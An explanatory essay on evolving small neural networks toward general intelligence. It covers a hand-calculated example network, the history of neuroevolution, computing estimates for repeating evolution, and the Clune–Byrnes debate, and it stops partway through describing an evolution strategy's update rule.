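# Evolving small neural networks as a route to intelligence, and why the results are hard to evaluate

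## What it means to evolve a neural network

Neuroevolution uses mutation and selection to design artificial neural networks. A computer program creates a population of networks, tests each one on a task, copies the better ones with small random changes, discards the rest, and repeats the cycle, often for hundreds of generations. The programmer has to decide how to score an attempt at the task, but not how the task should be done. Engineers have used the method since the late 1980s, for example to control mobile robots and video game characters. Some researchers hope it will also help create artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the whole range of human mental abilities. Evolution in nature produced the human brain, and the review *Designing neural networks through neuroevolution* (Stanley, Clune and colleagues, 2019) argues that imitating evolution in a computer could become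 a critical tool in that long pursuit.

Judging that hope takes some vocabulary, and a very small network supplies most of it.

### A network small enough to calculate by hand

An artificial neural network is a set of simple connected units that turns input numbers into output numbers. For example, a wheeled robot might have two light sensors, at its front left and front right, each giving a reading from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). Its network has two input units for the readings and one output unit that sets the steering from −1 (hard left) to +1 (hard right). Two more units, A and B, lie between the inputs and the output, and are called "hidden" because they don't connect directly to the sensors or the wheels. Each input connects to each hidden unit, and each hidden unit connects to the output. This makes six connections, each with a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects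 another.

Suppose the lamp stands to the left, so that the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right one 0.3. A hidden unit multiplies each reading by the weight of its connection, adds the results, and passes the sum through a squashing function. The one used here is the hyperbolic tangent, written tanh, which leaves small sums nearly unchanged and presses large ones towards −1 or +1. Give A the weights 1.5 (from the left sensor) and −1.0 (from the right), give B the weights −0.5 and 2.0, and give the output −1.2 (from A) and 0.8 (from B). Then:

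- A = tanh(1.5 × 0.8 − 1.0 × 0.3) = tanh(0.9) ≈ 0.72
- B = tanh(−0.5 × 0.8 + 2.0 × 0.3) = tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.20
- steering = tanh(−1.2 × 0.72 + 0.8 × 0.20) = tanh(−0.704) ≈ −0.61

The steering value is negative, so the robot turns left, towards the lamp. Now change a single weight, the −1.2, to 0.3. The same readings give a steering value of about +0.36, and the robot turns away. Nothing about the wiring has changed. (Working networks usually also add a constant, called a bias, to each unit's sum; the example leaves it out.)

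A feedforward network has no memory, because activity passes through it once and does not persist. A recurrent network has loops, so its past activity affects its present output. Either kind counts as small here if it has anywhere from a few connections to tens of thousands.

### One generation, step by step

To evolve the robot's network, a program needs a description of it that the program can copy and alter. The simplest is a list of the six weights: 1.5, −1.0, −0.5, 2.0, −1.2, 0.8. In the encyclopedia article *Neuroevolution*, Miikkulainen uses terms from biology, calling such a description the genotype and the working network built from it the phenotype. The distinction becomes important when the genotype, instead of listing one number per connection, is a recipe for growing a network much larger than itself. An agent is the network together with the real or simulated body through which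 it senses and acts.

The program also needs a fitness function, a rule that gives each candidate a score. For the robot, the score might be how much closer it is to the lamp after a minute. The experimenter determines what the search looks for mainly by choosing this rule, and any aim the experimenter leaves out has no effect on the search.

The textbook *Neuroevolution* (Risi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates one generation with a population of 100 random genotypes. The algorithm builds the network that each genotype describes, lets it attempt the task, and records its score. Each such test is one fitness evaluation. Selection keeps the 20 genotypes with the best scores and deletes the other 80, which are replaced by offspring of the survivors. Crossover makes a new list by taking each number at random from one of two parents, to try to combine their strengths. Mutation picks a weight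 in the new list and changes it at random, which can introduce a value that no survivor had. Once the population is back at 100, the next generation begins.

Most of the first random robots will spin on the spot or drive into a wall, but a few will drift towards the light, and their descendants make up the next generation. A search of 200 generations at this size takes 20,000 fitness evaluations. A run is one complete search from one random starting population. Because so much depends on chance, a single run provides little evidence about a method.

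Chance also affects the scores. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a chapter in the same textbook, describes a task in which an agent drives a simulated two-legged walker across terrain that the computer generates afresh for each trial. Some terrain is easy, so a poor walker can outscore a good one and take its place in the next generation. Without averaging, the best agent scored about 220 to 230 points. Scoring each candidate by its average over 16 terrains took sixteen times as much testing, but the final agent then averaged more than 300 points over 100 new trials, which is the official mark for solving the task.

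### Where the idea came from

The comparison between building a thinking machine and evolving one is about as old as the computer. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, asked how anyone could program a machine to pass for a person in written conversation. He estimated that sixty people working at his own rate might need fifty years to write the program by hand. He suggested instead building a simpler "child machine" and educating it. Nobody would build a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, in which the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in the machine to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

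He hoped that this would be faster than evolution, for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. Equally important, the experimenter does not have to rely on random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. Ordinary neuroevolution gives up most of these advantages, since an automatic score replaces the experimenter's judgment and the mutations are random. However, it uses a computer that can test thousands of candidates.

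Early experiments evolved structures other than neural networks, such as the finite-state machines in *Intelligent decision making through a simulation of evolution* (Fogel, Owens and Walsh, 1966). A finite-state machine has a handful of internal states and a table that gives the output symbol and next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. The machines had to predict the next symbol in a sequence. In each round, three parents produced three mutated offspring, and the best three of the six survived. John Holland's *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975) later became the landmark work on the genetic algorithm, the general name for a search that keeps a population, selects the better members, and mutates or recombines them.

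A genetic algorithm works the same way whatever its genotypes describe. *The Genesys System*, a project description from the University of California, Los Angeles, illustrates this with a system that evolved simulated ants to follow a crooked, broken trail on a grid. The ants' controllers could be either finite-state machines or neural networks. After 100 to 200 generations, a large fraction of the population followed the trail almost perfectly.

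Several papers on evolving neural networks appeared around 1989. In *Training Feedforward Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms*, Montana and Davis (1989) evolved a network to sort pieces of sonar images into interesting and uninteresting ones. The network had four inputs, two hidden layers of seven and ten units, and one output, with 126 weights including biases. They usually kept a population of 50 and compared variants of the algorithm by averaging ten runs of each. They reported that evolution beat the standard training method of the day on their data.

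### Four neighbouring methods

That standard method was backpropagation, which still trains nearly all large networks. It works from examples with known answers, or from some other measure of error that a computer can differentiate. It calculates the gradient, which lists how fast the error would change as each weight changed, and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. Evolution needs only a score for the finished attempt, so it can handle units that switch abruptly between on and off, or a task whose outcome is a win or a loss. It also discards a great deal of information, because a score shows that a network did badly without showing which weight was at fault.

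An early study showed the effect of that loss. Kitano (1990), in *Empirical Studies on the Speed of Convergence of Neural Network Training*, complained that other researchers could not repeat the sonar result, because the data were inaccessible and the paper did not describe its version of backpropagation. He used public problems, one of them with a network of the same shape as the robot's. Genetic search was at best as efficient as fast variants of backpropagation in very small networks, and far less efficient in larger ones. With sixteen inputs, four hidden units and sixteen outputs, the genetic algorithm went through about 1,950 new candidates before the error fell to a tenth of its maximum. Kitano counted testing one candidate as half a pass through the training data, which makes about 975 passes, while the fast variant needed about seven. According to Kitano, the genetic algorithm progressed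 quickly at first and then had trouble with fine adjustment. The textbook's comparison on handwritten digits also favours backpropagation, though less strongly. Backpropagation got 98.9% correct, the best evolutionary method 98.1% and a simple genetic algorithm 82.4%, from one run of each. There is usually little reason to evolve the weights when a gradient is available.

Reinforcement learning is harder to separate from neuroevolution, because the phrase names both a kind of problem and a family of methods. The problem is to learn from rewards when nobody can say what the right action would have been. Miikkulainen presents neuroevolution as one way of solving such problems, and the light-seeking robot is an example. The usual reinforcement-learning methods adjust a single agent using the rewards it collects step by step, though they can also learn from a reward that stays at zero until the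 last step. Evolution compares many agents by their total rewards at the end. Which does better seems to depend on the task and on how carefully the method is applied. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* reports that PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, averaged 240 to 250 points on the two-legged walker. That is well below the agent evolved using average scores over 16 terrains, but above the agent evolved without averaging, so evolution alone may not account for the better result.

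Architecture search evolves a network's design and leaves the weights to gradient training. Harp, Samad and Guha (1989), in *Designing Application-Specific Neural Networks Using the Genetic Algorithm*, did this while others were evolving weights. Their genotypes described a network's structure and training settings, and backpropagation then trained the network. The resulting networks performed significantly better than those in the random starting population, which is a weak baseline. In modern versions, a design's fitness may be the network's accuracy after training. Some methods evolve wiring and weights together, and NEAT is the best known of these.

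Most of the recent attention has gone to a newer, related approach, in which a language model proposes changes to a computer program and automatic tests determine which versions are kept. Google DeepMind presented one such system, AlphaEvolve, in 2025. The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to coding agents, which are language models equipped with tools for writing and testing software, and keeps an archive of variants from which later ones can branch. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, Population-Centered Evolution, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged and evolves the harness, meaning the prompts, tools and sequence of steps through which the model works. In one case, a language model compared 17 attempts at the same programming task by different variants and found that ten had ended with an empty answer. It traced the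 fault in the chosen parent to a routine that let it finish without checking. The offspring included a check and a limited number of repair attempts.

After ten generations of two offspring each, the success rate rose from 52.0% to 72.1% on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. A rival evolutionary method using the same language model reached 68.9%. Selection had also used 60 of the 200 tasks, so these figures do not purely measure performance on unseen tasks, but the advantage over the rival held on the unseen tasks too.

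Using a language model to choose mutations looks to me closer to Turing's proposal than neuroevolution is, because the model can diagnose what needs changing. For the same reason, the results transfer poorly to small networks. Twenty offspring can be enough when a model that has already learned to program does the hard part of choosing the changes, but random changes to a list of weights have no such help.

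### Three questions about a finished agent

Suppose the search is over and the best robot drives to the lamp with a high score. The score measures how the robot did under the test conditions. It may partly reflect luck, because the robot was selected for scoring highest among thousands, some of which did well by chance. This happens even in careful work. On a second set of programming tasks, the agent that Yan and colleagues selected had solved all 60 during the search, but it averaged 96% when they ran it on the same 60 five more times.

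An interpretation here explains how a network produces its behaviour and correctly predicts what happens when somebody alters it. The robot's network has only six weights, so it is easy to interpret. Unit A pulls the steering to the left when the left side is bright, and unit B mostly pulls it to the right when the right side is bright. Disconnecting B should therefore make the robot turn more sharply towards a lamp on its left, and it does. At the original readings, the steering moves from −0.61 to −0.70. Nobody can read off such an explanation from a network with a few thousand weights and some loops, even if it scores well.

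Verification means proving that a network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. For the robot, the property might be that it always steers left when the left sensor reads brighter than the right. This network lacks that property, although its high score and the account of A and B make the property seem likely. When the left sensor reads 0.55 and the right reads 0.50, the same six weights give a steering value of about +0.12, so the robot turns right, away from the lamp.

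## The argument that evolution can be repeated in a computer

People who hope to evolve an intelligent machine can point out that evolution has already produced intelligent animals. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) argues from two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, people can probably do it too within centuries. Chalmers reasons that evolution works without intelligence or forethought, so designers who have both should get there much faster.

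Chalmers notes that a critic might say evolution had supernatural help, needed a history too complex to duplicate, or needed enormous luck. To answer these objections, he adds "mechanically and non-miraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise easier to accept, but the first now includes the claim that evolution did not depend on extraordinary luck, and the fact that humans exist is not enough to establish this.

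The argument also leaves the method open. Chalmers mentions evolving a population of artificial systems as one possibility, alongside learning algorithms, direct programming and copying a brain neuron by neuron. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, therefore separate two arguments. One treats evolution's success as a sign that the problem is not too difficult, so that engineers will probably solve it somehow. The other, which they call the argument from evolutionary algorithms, is about repeating evolution in a computer:

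1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing human intelligence is not hard for an evolutionary process.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat the relevant natural selection on a human timescale.
4. So before long, genetic algorithms will be able to produce human-level intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom treat the first premise as well established. The second and third are much less certain, and for small networks the argument also needs a premise that is not on the list.

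### Whether evolution was lucky

Intelligent beings who study their past will find that evolution produced them, whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe the result. Someone who heard only about the successful runs of a genetic algorithm would be in the same position, unable to tell how many runs had failed.

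Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such a position, and two principles dominate the debate. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from some class of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Everyone in that class comes from a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so coming from such a planet is no evidence about how often evolution does so.

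Under the Self-Indication Assumption, a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, observers like us should exist on far more planets, so our existence is strong evidence that it does.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. Before looking at the room number, a person who uses only the Self-Sampling Assumption should think heads and tails equally likely. A person who also uses the Self-Indication Assumption should think tails a hundred times likelier than heads. If the number then turns out to be 7, the first person should become about 99% sure of heads, while the second should think heads and tails equally likely.

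Applied to evolution, the Self-Indication Assumption multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this would outweigh contrary evidence of a trillion trillion to one. The assumption would support the second premise with almost no biological evidence, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. It also turns any small chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like oneself into a certainty. Readers who cannot accept that have to look at the biological record.

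The evolutionary record contains useful evidence even under the Self-Sampling Assumption. The selection effect guarantees only that every step leading to humans happened at least once, not that any step happened twice. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved large central nervous systems, memory and tool use independently. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves and use deception to protect their food stores. Without prior training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

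This is called convergent evolution, and it suggests that evolving a crow's brain from a worm's nerves was not the improbable part. It does not show that human-level intelligence was likely to evolve. A crow's brain may work in a way that cannot be extended to human-level intelligence, as the methods of a chess program do not carry over to other tasks. Octopuses, crows and humans also share a common ancestor, so the convergence between them is not evidence of how much luck it took to produce that ancestor. Finally, nobody has found a second case of human-level intelligence. That may mean that the final step to human level was hard, or only that the first species to complete it took over and prevented a second.

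Timing gives mixed evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, which is currently estimated to be able to support life for about 5.5 billion years in total. The typical time for intelligence to evolve could be almost anything, so it would be a coincidence if it were close to the lifetime of a planet. If it were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared earlier. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, and that most Earth-like planets therefore never produce intelligence. His conclusion counts against the second premise.

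However, the same model limits how many improbable events there can have been. A step is hard if its expected waiting time is longer than the whole habitable period. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is then proportional to *tⁿ*. If 1.1 billion of Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years remain, intelligence appeared after 80% of the time available. Among planets that produce intelligence through seven hard steps, 0.8⁷, or 21%, would produce it that early. With fifty hard steps, the share falls to about one in 70,000. So evolution is very unlikely to have needed hundreds of hard steps in a row.

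The calculation limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom use an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and only the successes are reported. Even if one lock takes a million years on average, the reported times for it will average about a fifth or a third of an hour, much like those for a lock that takes ten hours. A single step with a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would therefore fit the record just as well as a moderately unlikely one.

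For a programmer, it matters where the hard steps were. The origin of life may have been one, but nobody has to repeat it to evolve a neural network. The model also implies that probably at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor. The first neurons are more worrying, because Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems evolved only once. They might therefore have been very hard to evolve, and artificial units might lack some subtle feature that later evolution depended on. The second premise looks fairly safe for the period between simple nervous systems and clever animals, but there is too little evidence to rule out great luck before or after it.

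### How much computing evolution would take

The third premise is about computing power. Shulman and Bostrom begin their estimate by excluding the evolution of the chemistry that powers a cell, which a programmer can skip because computers run on electricity. They count only the neurons of animals, because testing a candidate for intelligence plausibly means simulating its brain while it develops and learns.

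Most animals are very small. The world contains about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each had about 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, they would have 10²⁴ in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to allow for other animals, giving 10²⁵. This estimate is deliberately high, since most smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Our own ancestors hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ humans with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, or fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

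The simulation has to cover a billion years in one year, so it must run 10⁹ times faster than life. That leaves the cost of simulating one neuron for one second, which depends on the amount of detail. The unit of cost is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Multiplying the three quantities gives the speed that the computer would need:

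| How the computer models neurons | FLOP per second for each neuron | FLOP per second for the whole simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Systems of neurons treated as single units | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple individual neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1,200,000 | about 10⁴⁰ |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | about 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

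The paper gives the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper end agrees with the inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too small. It would be correct only if simulating a neuron for one second took a thousandth of an operation.

The difference affects Shulman and Bostrom's claim that a century of progress in computing would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would multiply the supercomputer's speed by about 10¹⁵, taking it to 10³¹ operations per second. That would just about reach the bottom of the range as printed, but the claim holds on the corrected figures, because the supercomputer would still be too slow by a factor of a thousand.

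Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in her 2020 biological anchors report, which forecast when advanced AI would arrive. One of the report's several guesses at the computation required, the evolution anchor, is the amount that all animal brains have performed since neurons first appeared. Sempere quotes the calculation in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*. Neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra took the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she put at about 10,000 FLOP per second, and assumed a population of 10²¹. This population would perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period.

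Cotra's figure is a total, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's is a speed. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so their corrected range comes to between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP in all. The two estimates nearly meet at the bottom, which is mildly reassuring, though both rest on rough guesses about vast numbers of tiny animals. (The essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back at Cotra's forecast from 2026, gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵. The numbers in the passage that Sempere quotes multiply to 10⁴¹.)

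Training even the largest neural networks has taken far less computation than this. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, lists the language model Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model. Cotra's total is about a hundred trillion times larger than that figure.

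The time needed to close that gap depends on which trend continues. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, and at that rate it would reach 10⁴¹ in about twenty years. But some of this growth comes from companies spending more, and spending cannot keep multiplying for long. If budgets stayed the same and hardware improved at the rate Shulman and Bostrom used, reaching 10⁴¹ would take more than ninety years. That would still count as "before long" in Chalmers's generous sense, provided hardware kept improving for that long.

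All these figures leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Sempere argues that a simulation has to include this environment because an animal's neurons respond to what it senses, just as a program that learns the board game Go needs a simulated board. He is unsure how detailed the environment would have to be. The video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second to run, while simulating a planet with a complex atmosphere could require more computing power than existing supercomputers have. As an extreme case, giving each of Cotra's nematodes its own copy of Minecraft would multiply the total by 50 million. Animals can share a world, so the actual increase would presumably be much smaller.

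Sempere's friend Misha Yagudin replied that the objection matters only if simulating the world takes much more computation than simulating the brains. An extra 10% would be negligible given the estimate's uncertainty, while a factor of 10¹⁰ would ruin the estimate. With small networks, simulating the world probably does take more computation. The light-seeking robot's network needs about a dozen arithmetic steps for each steering decision, and simulating the robot's wheels, its sensors and the walls around it could easily take far more.

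Ahuja and Schmidt tried to quantify the objection in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, but made little headway. They instead estimated how much computation living things could have done if they had used all the energy Earth has received from the Sun as efficiently as a human brain does. The result was 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, or 2 × 10⁴⁰ at the efficiency of the whole human body. Both figures are slightly below Cotra's, which suggests that she did not badly underestimate the computation done by brains. The estimates do not settle Sempere's question, because a programmer would also need computation to simulate the physical world in which animals evolved.

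One reply to these large numbers is that nobody needs to copy evolution so closely. Natural selection did not specifically favour intelligence. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so cleverer animals often did worse than simpler ones. Much selection also acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom argue that a programmer could avoid much of this waste, for example by selecting directly for reasoning and gradually making the tests more difficult. They also doubt that the simulated world has to resemble nature, since a simpler one designed to reward abstract reasoning might work better.

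This is the strongest defence of the third premise, but it doesn't include a single estimate of how much computation would be saved. Shulman and Bostrom say that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The gap between the largest training runs and Cotra's total is about 14 orders of magnitude. Savings of 5 would leave repeating evolution almost as infeasible as before, while savings of 25 would have made it feasible years ago. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that it is doubtful whether the savings would be large enough.

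### Whether a small network is big enough

Even if all its premises were true, the argument would not show that small networks can be intelligent. Evolution started with tiny nervous systems, but it reached human intelligence with a brain of nearly 10¹¹ neurons. Someone who works with networks of at most tens of thousands of connections must therefore also assume either that a small network can be generally intelligent or that a small genotype can grow or train a large network that is.

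The first option looks unlikely. A network with 10,000 weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, takes up 40 kilobytes. It can hold at most that much information, and in practice it holds less, because a tiny change in a weight often doesn't change what the network does. As plain text, 40 kilobytes is about 7,000 words, the length of a long magazine article. If a person's vocabulary of 20,000 words filled that space, each word would have two bytes for its sound, spelling, meaning and grammar, and there would be no room for any other knowledge.

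A defender could answer that general intelligence is the ability to learn, so the knowledge does not have to be there from the start. But the network still has to store what it learns. If it does so in its weights, the same limit applies, and the temporary activity of a small recurrent network does not offer much more room. The network could use an external memory, as people use notebooks, but it would have to understand its notes when it read them back.

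Small brains can do a lot. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000. All three find food and navigate, and ants and bees also live in complex societies. Their brains are still much larger than the networks at issue, because each neuron has many connections. Even a bee lacks the general intelligence that repeating evolution is supposed to produce.

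The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau presented in 2025, is an artificial case. It has about 7 million weights, far fewer than a language model has, and applies them repeatedly to improve a draft answer. It solved about 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which require working out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids, and about 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. This shows that repeated use can partly make up for a lack of size. However, the network was trained on puzzles of this kind, using gradient descent rather than evolution. It is also far larger than a network of tens of thousands of connections, and is good at only a few kinds of puzzle.

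The second option, a small genotype for a large network, has better support from biology. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A brain with nearly 10¹¹ neurons and a thousand connections per neuron would have about 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a plain list of the brain's wiring would need nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

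In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". Since the genome cannot list the connections, it has to contain compact rules for making them. Zador argued that much of what animals can do comes from these rules rather than from learning after birth. If he is right, evolution took a very long time to produce a good, compact set of rules, and a programmer might search for such a set too.

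The recipe may not be very short. The genome's 750 megabytes are nearly 19,000 times the size of the 40-kilobyte network. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, so the part that matters must be smaller, but nobody knows by how much. This option also loses most of the computational advantage that made small networks attractive. Each fitness evaluation takes a lot of computation even if the description is small, because the program has to grow the large network, and perhaps let it learn for a long time, before it can score a genotype.

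### Evolving the learner or designing it

Clune (2019) accepts this and builds on it in *AI-GAs*, the most developed modern version of the argument. He proposes an AI-generating algorithm, a search that would start from something simple and automatically discover how to produce general AI. He contrasts it with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers invent the parts of an intelligent machine one by one and then try to combine them. His incomplete list of possible parts has dozens of entries, including kinds of memory, ways of exploring and methods of planning. Clune thinks combining them all could be extraordinarily difficult, because a part that works well with some others may fail with the rest.

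An AI-generating algorithm would automate the design of the network, the rules by which it learns, and the environments in which it learns. Clune considers automating the environments the hardest of the three and the least studied. His group took a first step with POET, a system that generates obstacle courses while it evolves walkers to cross them. The search need not be purely evolutionary, since gradient methods could do part of it, and researchers could supply some of the basic components, such as the types of artificial neuron.

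Clune gives two main reasons for optimism. The first is that learned systems have been replacing hand-designed ones. Researchers in computer vision used to write programs by hand to detect edges and other features, but since about 2012 networks that learn their own features have done better. Clune expects the same to happen to the design of learning systems themselves, and he points out that an automated search had already produced the best network designs on two standard image-recognition tests. The second reason is that evolution has already produced intelligence on Earth, which he argues makes it the only approach certain to work.

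The second reason is weaker than it seems, because life on Earth is evidence only that a simple algorithm can produce intelligence when it has a planet and billions of years to work with. Clune admits that this took unfathomable amounts of computation, and that nobody yet knows how to get the same result with much less. His argument therefore still depends on the doubtful third premise, although that premise might be easier to satisfy if the search adjusted learning rules instead of every connection.

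In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes thinks Clune's kind of search is unlikely to be the first way people create AGI. He distinguishes an outer algorithm, which searches, from an inner algorithm, which the search finds. In nature, evolution was the outer algorithm and the brain was the inner one. Many people assume that an intelligent machine will be made the same way, by an automatic search that does most of the design and produces something people can't understand.

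Byrnes instead compares the genome to the code that engineers write, learning during a lifetime to training, and the adult mind to the trained network. In this comparison, engineers do the work that evolution did. People invented the standard learning algorithms and wrote them by hand, and Byrnes expects people to develop the important future ones in the same way. He accepts that automatic search will help choose settings, such as the number of layers, but he does not count that as designing a learner from scratch.

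He also gives a reason why this should continue. An automatic search works best for programs that are quick to run but too complicated for people to write. A program that recognises objects in photographs fits this description because it takes a fraction of a second to test and has to deal with the endless variety of things in the world. Learning algorithms have neither property, since testing one can take weeks on a very large computer and the principles behind it tend to be simple and general.

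Both the original argument and this objection use flight as an example. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, noted that birds, bats and insects had shown flight to be possible long before people managed it, and he thought evolved intelligence should give us similar confidence. Byrnes points out that the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but did not evolve an aircraft over many generations. Both can be right, because a natural example can show that a goal is reachable without showing that people should use nature's method to reach it.

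Clune and Byrnes disagree mainly about how complicated a general learner has to be. If it consists of a few simple principles, engineers can probably find them, and an enormous search would be a waste. If it needs hundreds of parts that interact in unpredictable ways, engineers may get stuck, and a search that tests the whole combination has an advantage. But the search might fail too, because the same interactions would make most random changes harmful.

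### What large trained networks change

Most of these arguments appeared before large language models, which can write programs, solve mathematical problems and converse about almost any subject. Companies built these models with about 10²⁷ FLOP or less, a tiny fraction of what Cotra attributed to evolution. This supports the claim that people can obtain broad mental abilities without repeating all of evolution's computation. It also fits the argument from problem difficulty and makes Chalmers's conclusion easier to believe.

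Language models give much less support to the argument from evolutionary algorithms. They learn by gradient descent, which wastes much less information than evolution does. They also learn from an immense amount of human writing, a product of intelligence that the animals that evolved into humans didn't have. Either difference could explain much of why language models needed less computation than evolution, and someone evolving networks from random weights in a simulated world would have neither advantage.

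Progress in algorithms may not carry over to searches by mutation and selection. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient per year, while the real gain was about 200%. If evolutionary searches improved at that rate, they could make up 14 orders of magnitude in about thirty years. However, the measured gains come mostly from training large networks by gradient descent, and there is no particular reason why a better way to train a language model should also make random mutation more efficient.

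The models are also relevant to the dispute between Clune and Byrnes. Byrnes cites GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as evidence that a simple learning algorithm designed by people can acquire a great deal of common sense. That favours his view of where the outer algorithm comes from. But the trained network is also a good example of Clune's trend, because it learned about grammar and geography without anyone writing that knowledge by hand.

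The evidence from large networks is mostly discouraging for small ones. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and its successors have used thousands of times more computation. This does not prove that intelligence needs such size, since people have put far more money and effort into large networks than into small ones. But the success of gradient training removes some of the reason for trying evolution. Shulman and Bostrom remarked that there would be no need for an argument from evolution if engineers were clever enough to solve problems that blind evolution could hardly solve at all. That condition comes closer to being met as gradient training improves.

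## How the weights are evolved, and what size costs

Once an experimenter has fixed the shape of a network, they only have to find good values for its *d* weights. They usually use one of two methods. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of lists of weights and breeds new lists from the best ones. An evolution strategy keeps a single list and shifts it a little after each batch of random trials.

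### A genetic algorithm in full

Crossover is optional, and the simplest genetic algorithms rely on mutation alone. The experimenter chooses the population size *N*, the number of parents *T* and the mutation strength σ (the Greek letter sigma). The program then takes these steps:

1. Create *N* lists of *d* small random numbers.
2. Build the network that each list describes, test it and record its score.
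3. Rank the lists by score, keep the top *T* as parents and delete the rest once they have been replaced.
4. Copy the single best list into the next generation unchanged.
5. Fill the other *N* − 1 places with offspring. For each one, pick a parent at random, copy its list, and add a different random number to every weight. These numbers come from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ.
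6. Return to step 2, unless the best score is high enough or the computing budget has run out.

Step 3 is truncation selection, in which every list above the cut has the same chance of reproducing and the rest have none. Step 4 is elitism, which ensures that the best score never falls from one generation to the next if a list always gets the same score. If scores depend partly on chance, elitism can preserve a list that was merely lucky.

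The mutation strength, σ, has to suit the size of the network. Mutation changes each of the network's *d* weights a little, which moves them a total distance of about σ√*d*. With σ = 0.1, that distance is about 0.25 for a network of six weights and 10 for one of 10,000.

Suppose fitness falls with the square of the distance from one ideal list, and the current list is about 1.4 away from it. With two weights and σ = 0.1, nearly half of mutations improve fitness. With 100 weights, only about one in 4,000 does, because almost all of the random movement leads away from the ideal. Reducing σ to 0.01 raises the share to more than a third, but each mutation then moves the list only a tenth as far.

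### An evolution strategy in full

The first evolution strategy, which Ingo Rechenberg described in 1965, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better. As Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues recount in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026), later versions stopped picking winners and combined all the candidates in a weighted sum. The usual modern form works like this:

1. Start with one list of weights.
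2. Draw *n* perturbations, ε₁ to εₙ. Each is a list of *d* random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. For each perturbation, multiply it by σ, add it to the weights, test the resulting network and record its score, *F*.
4. Update the weights, where α is a step size that the experimenter chooses:

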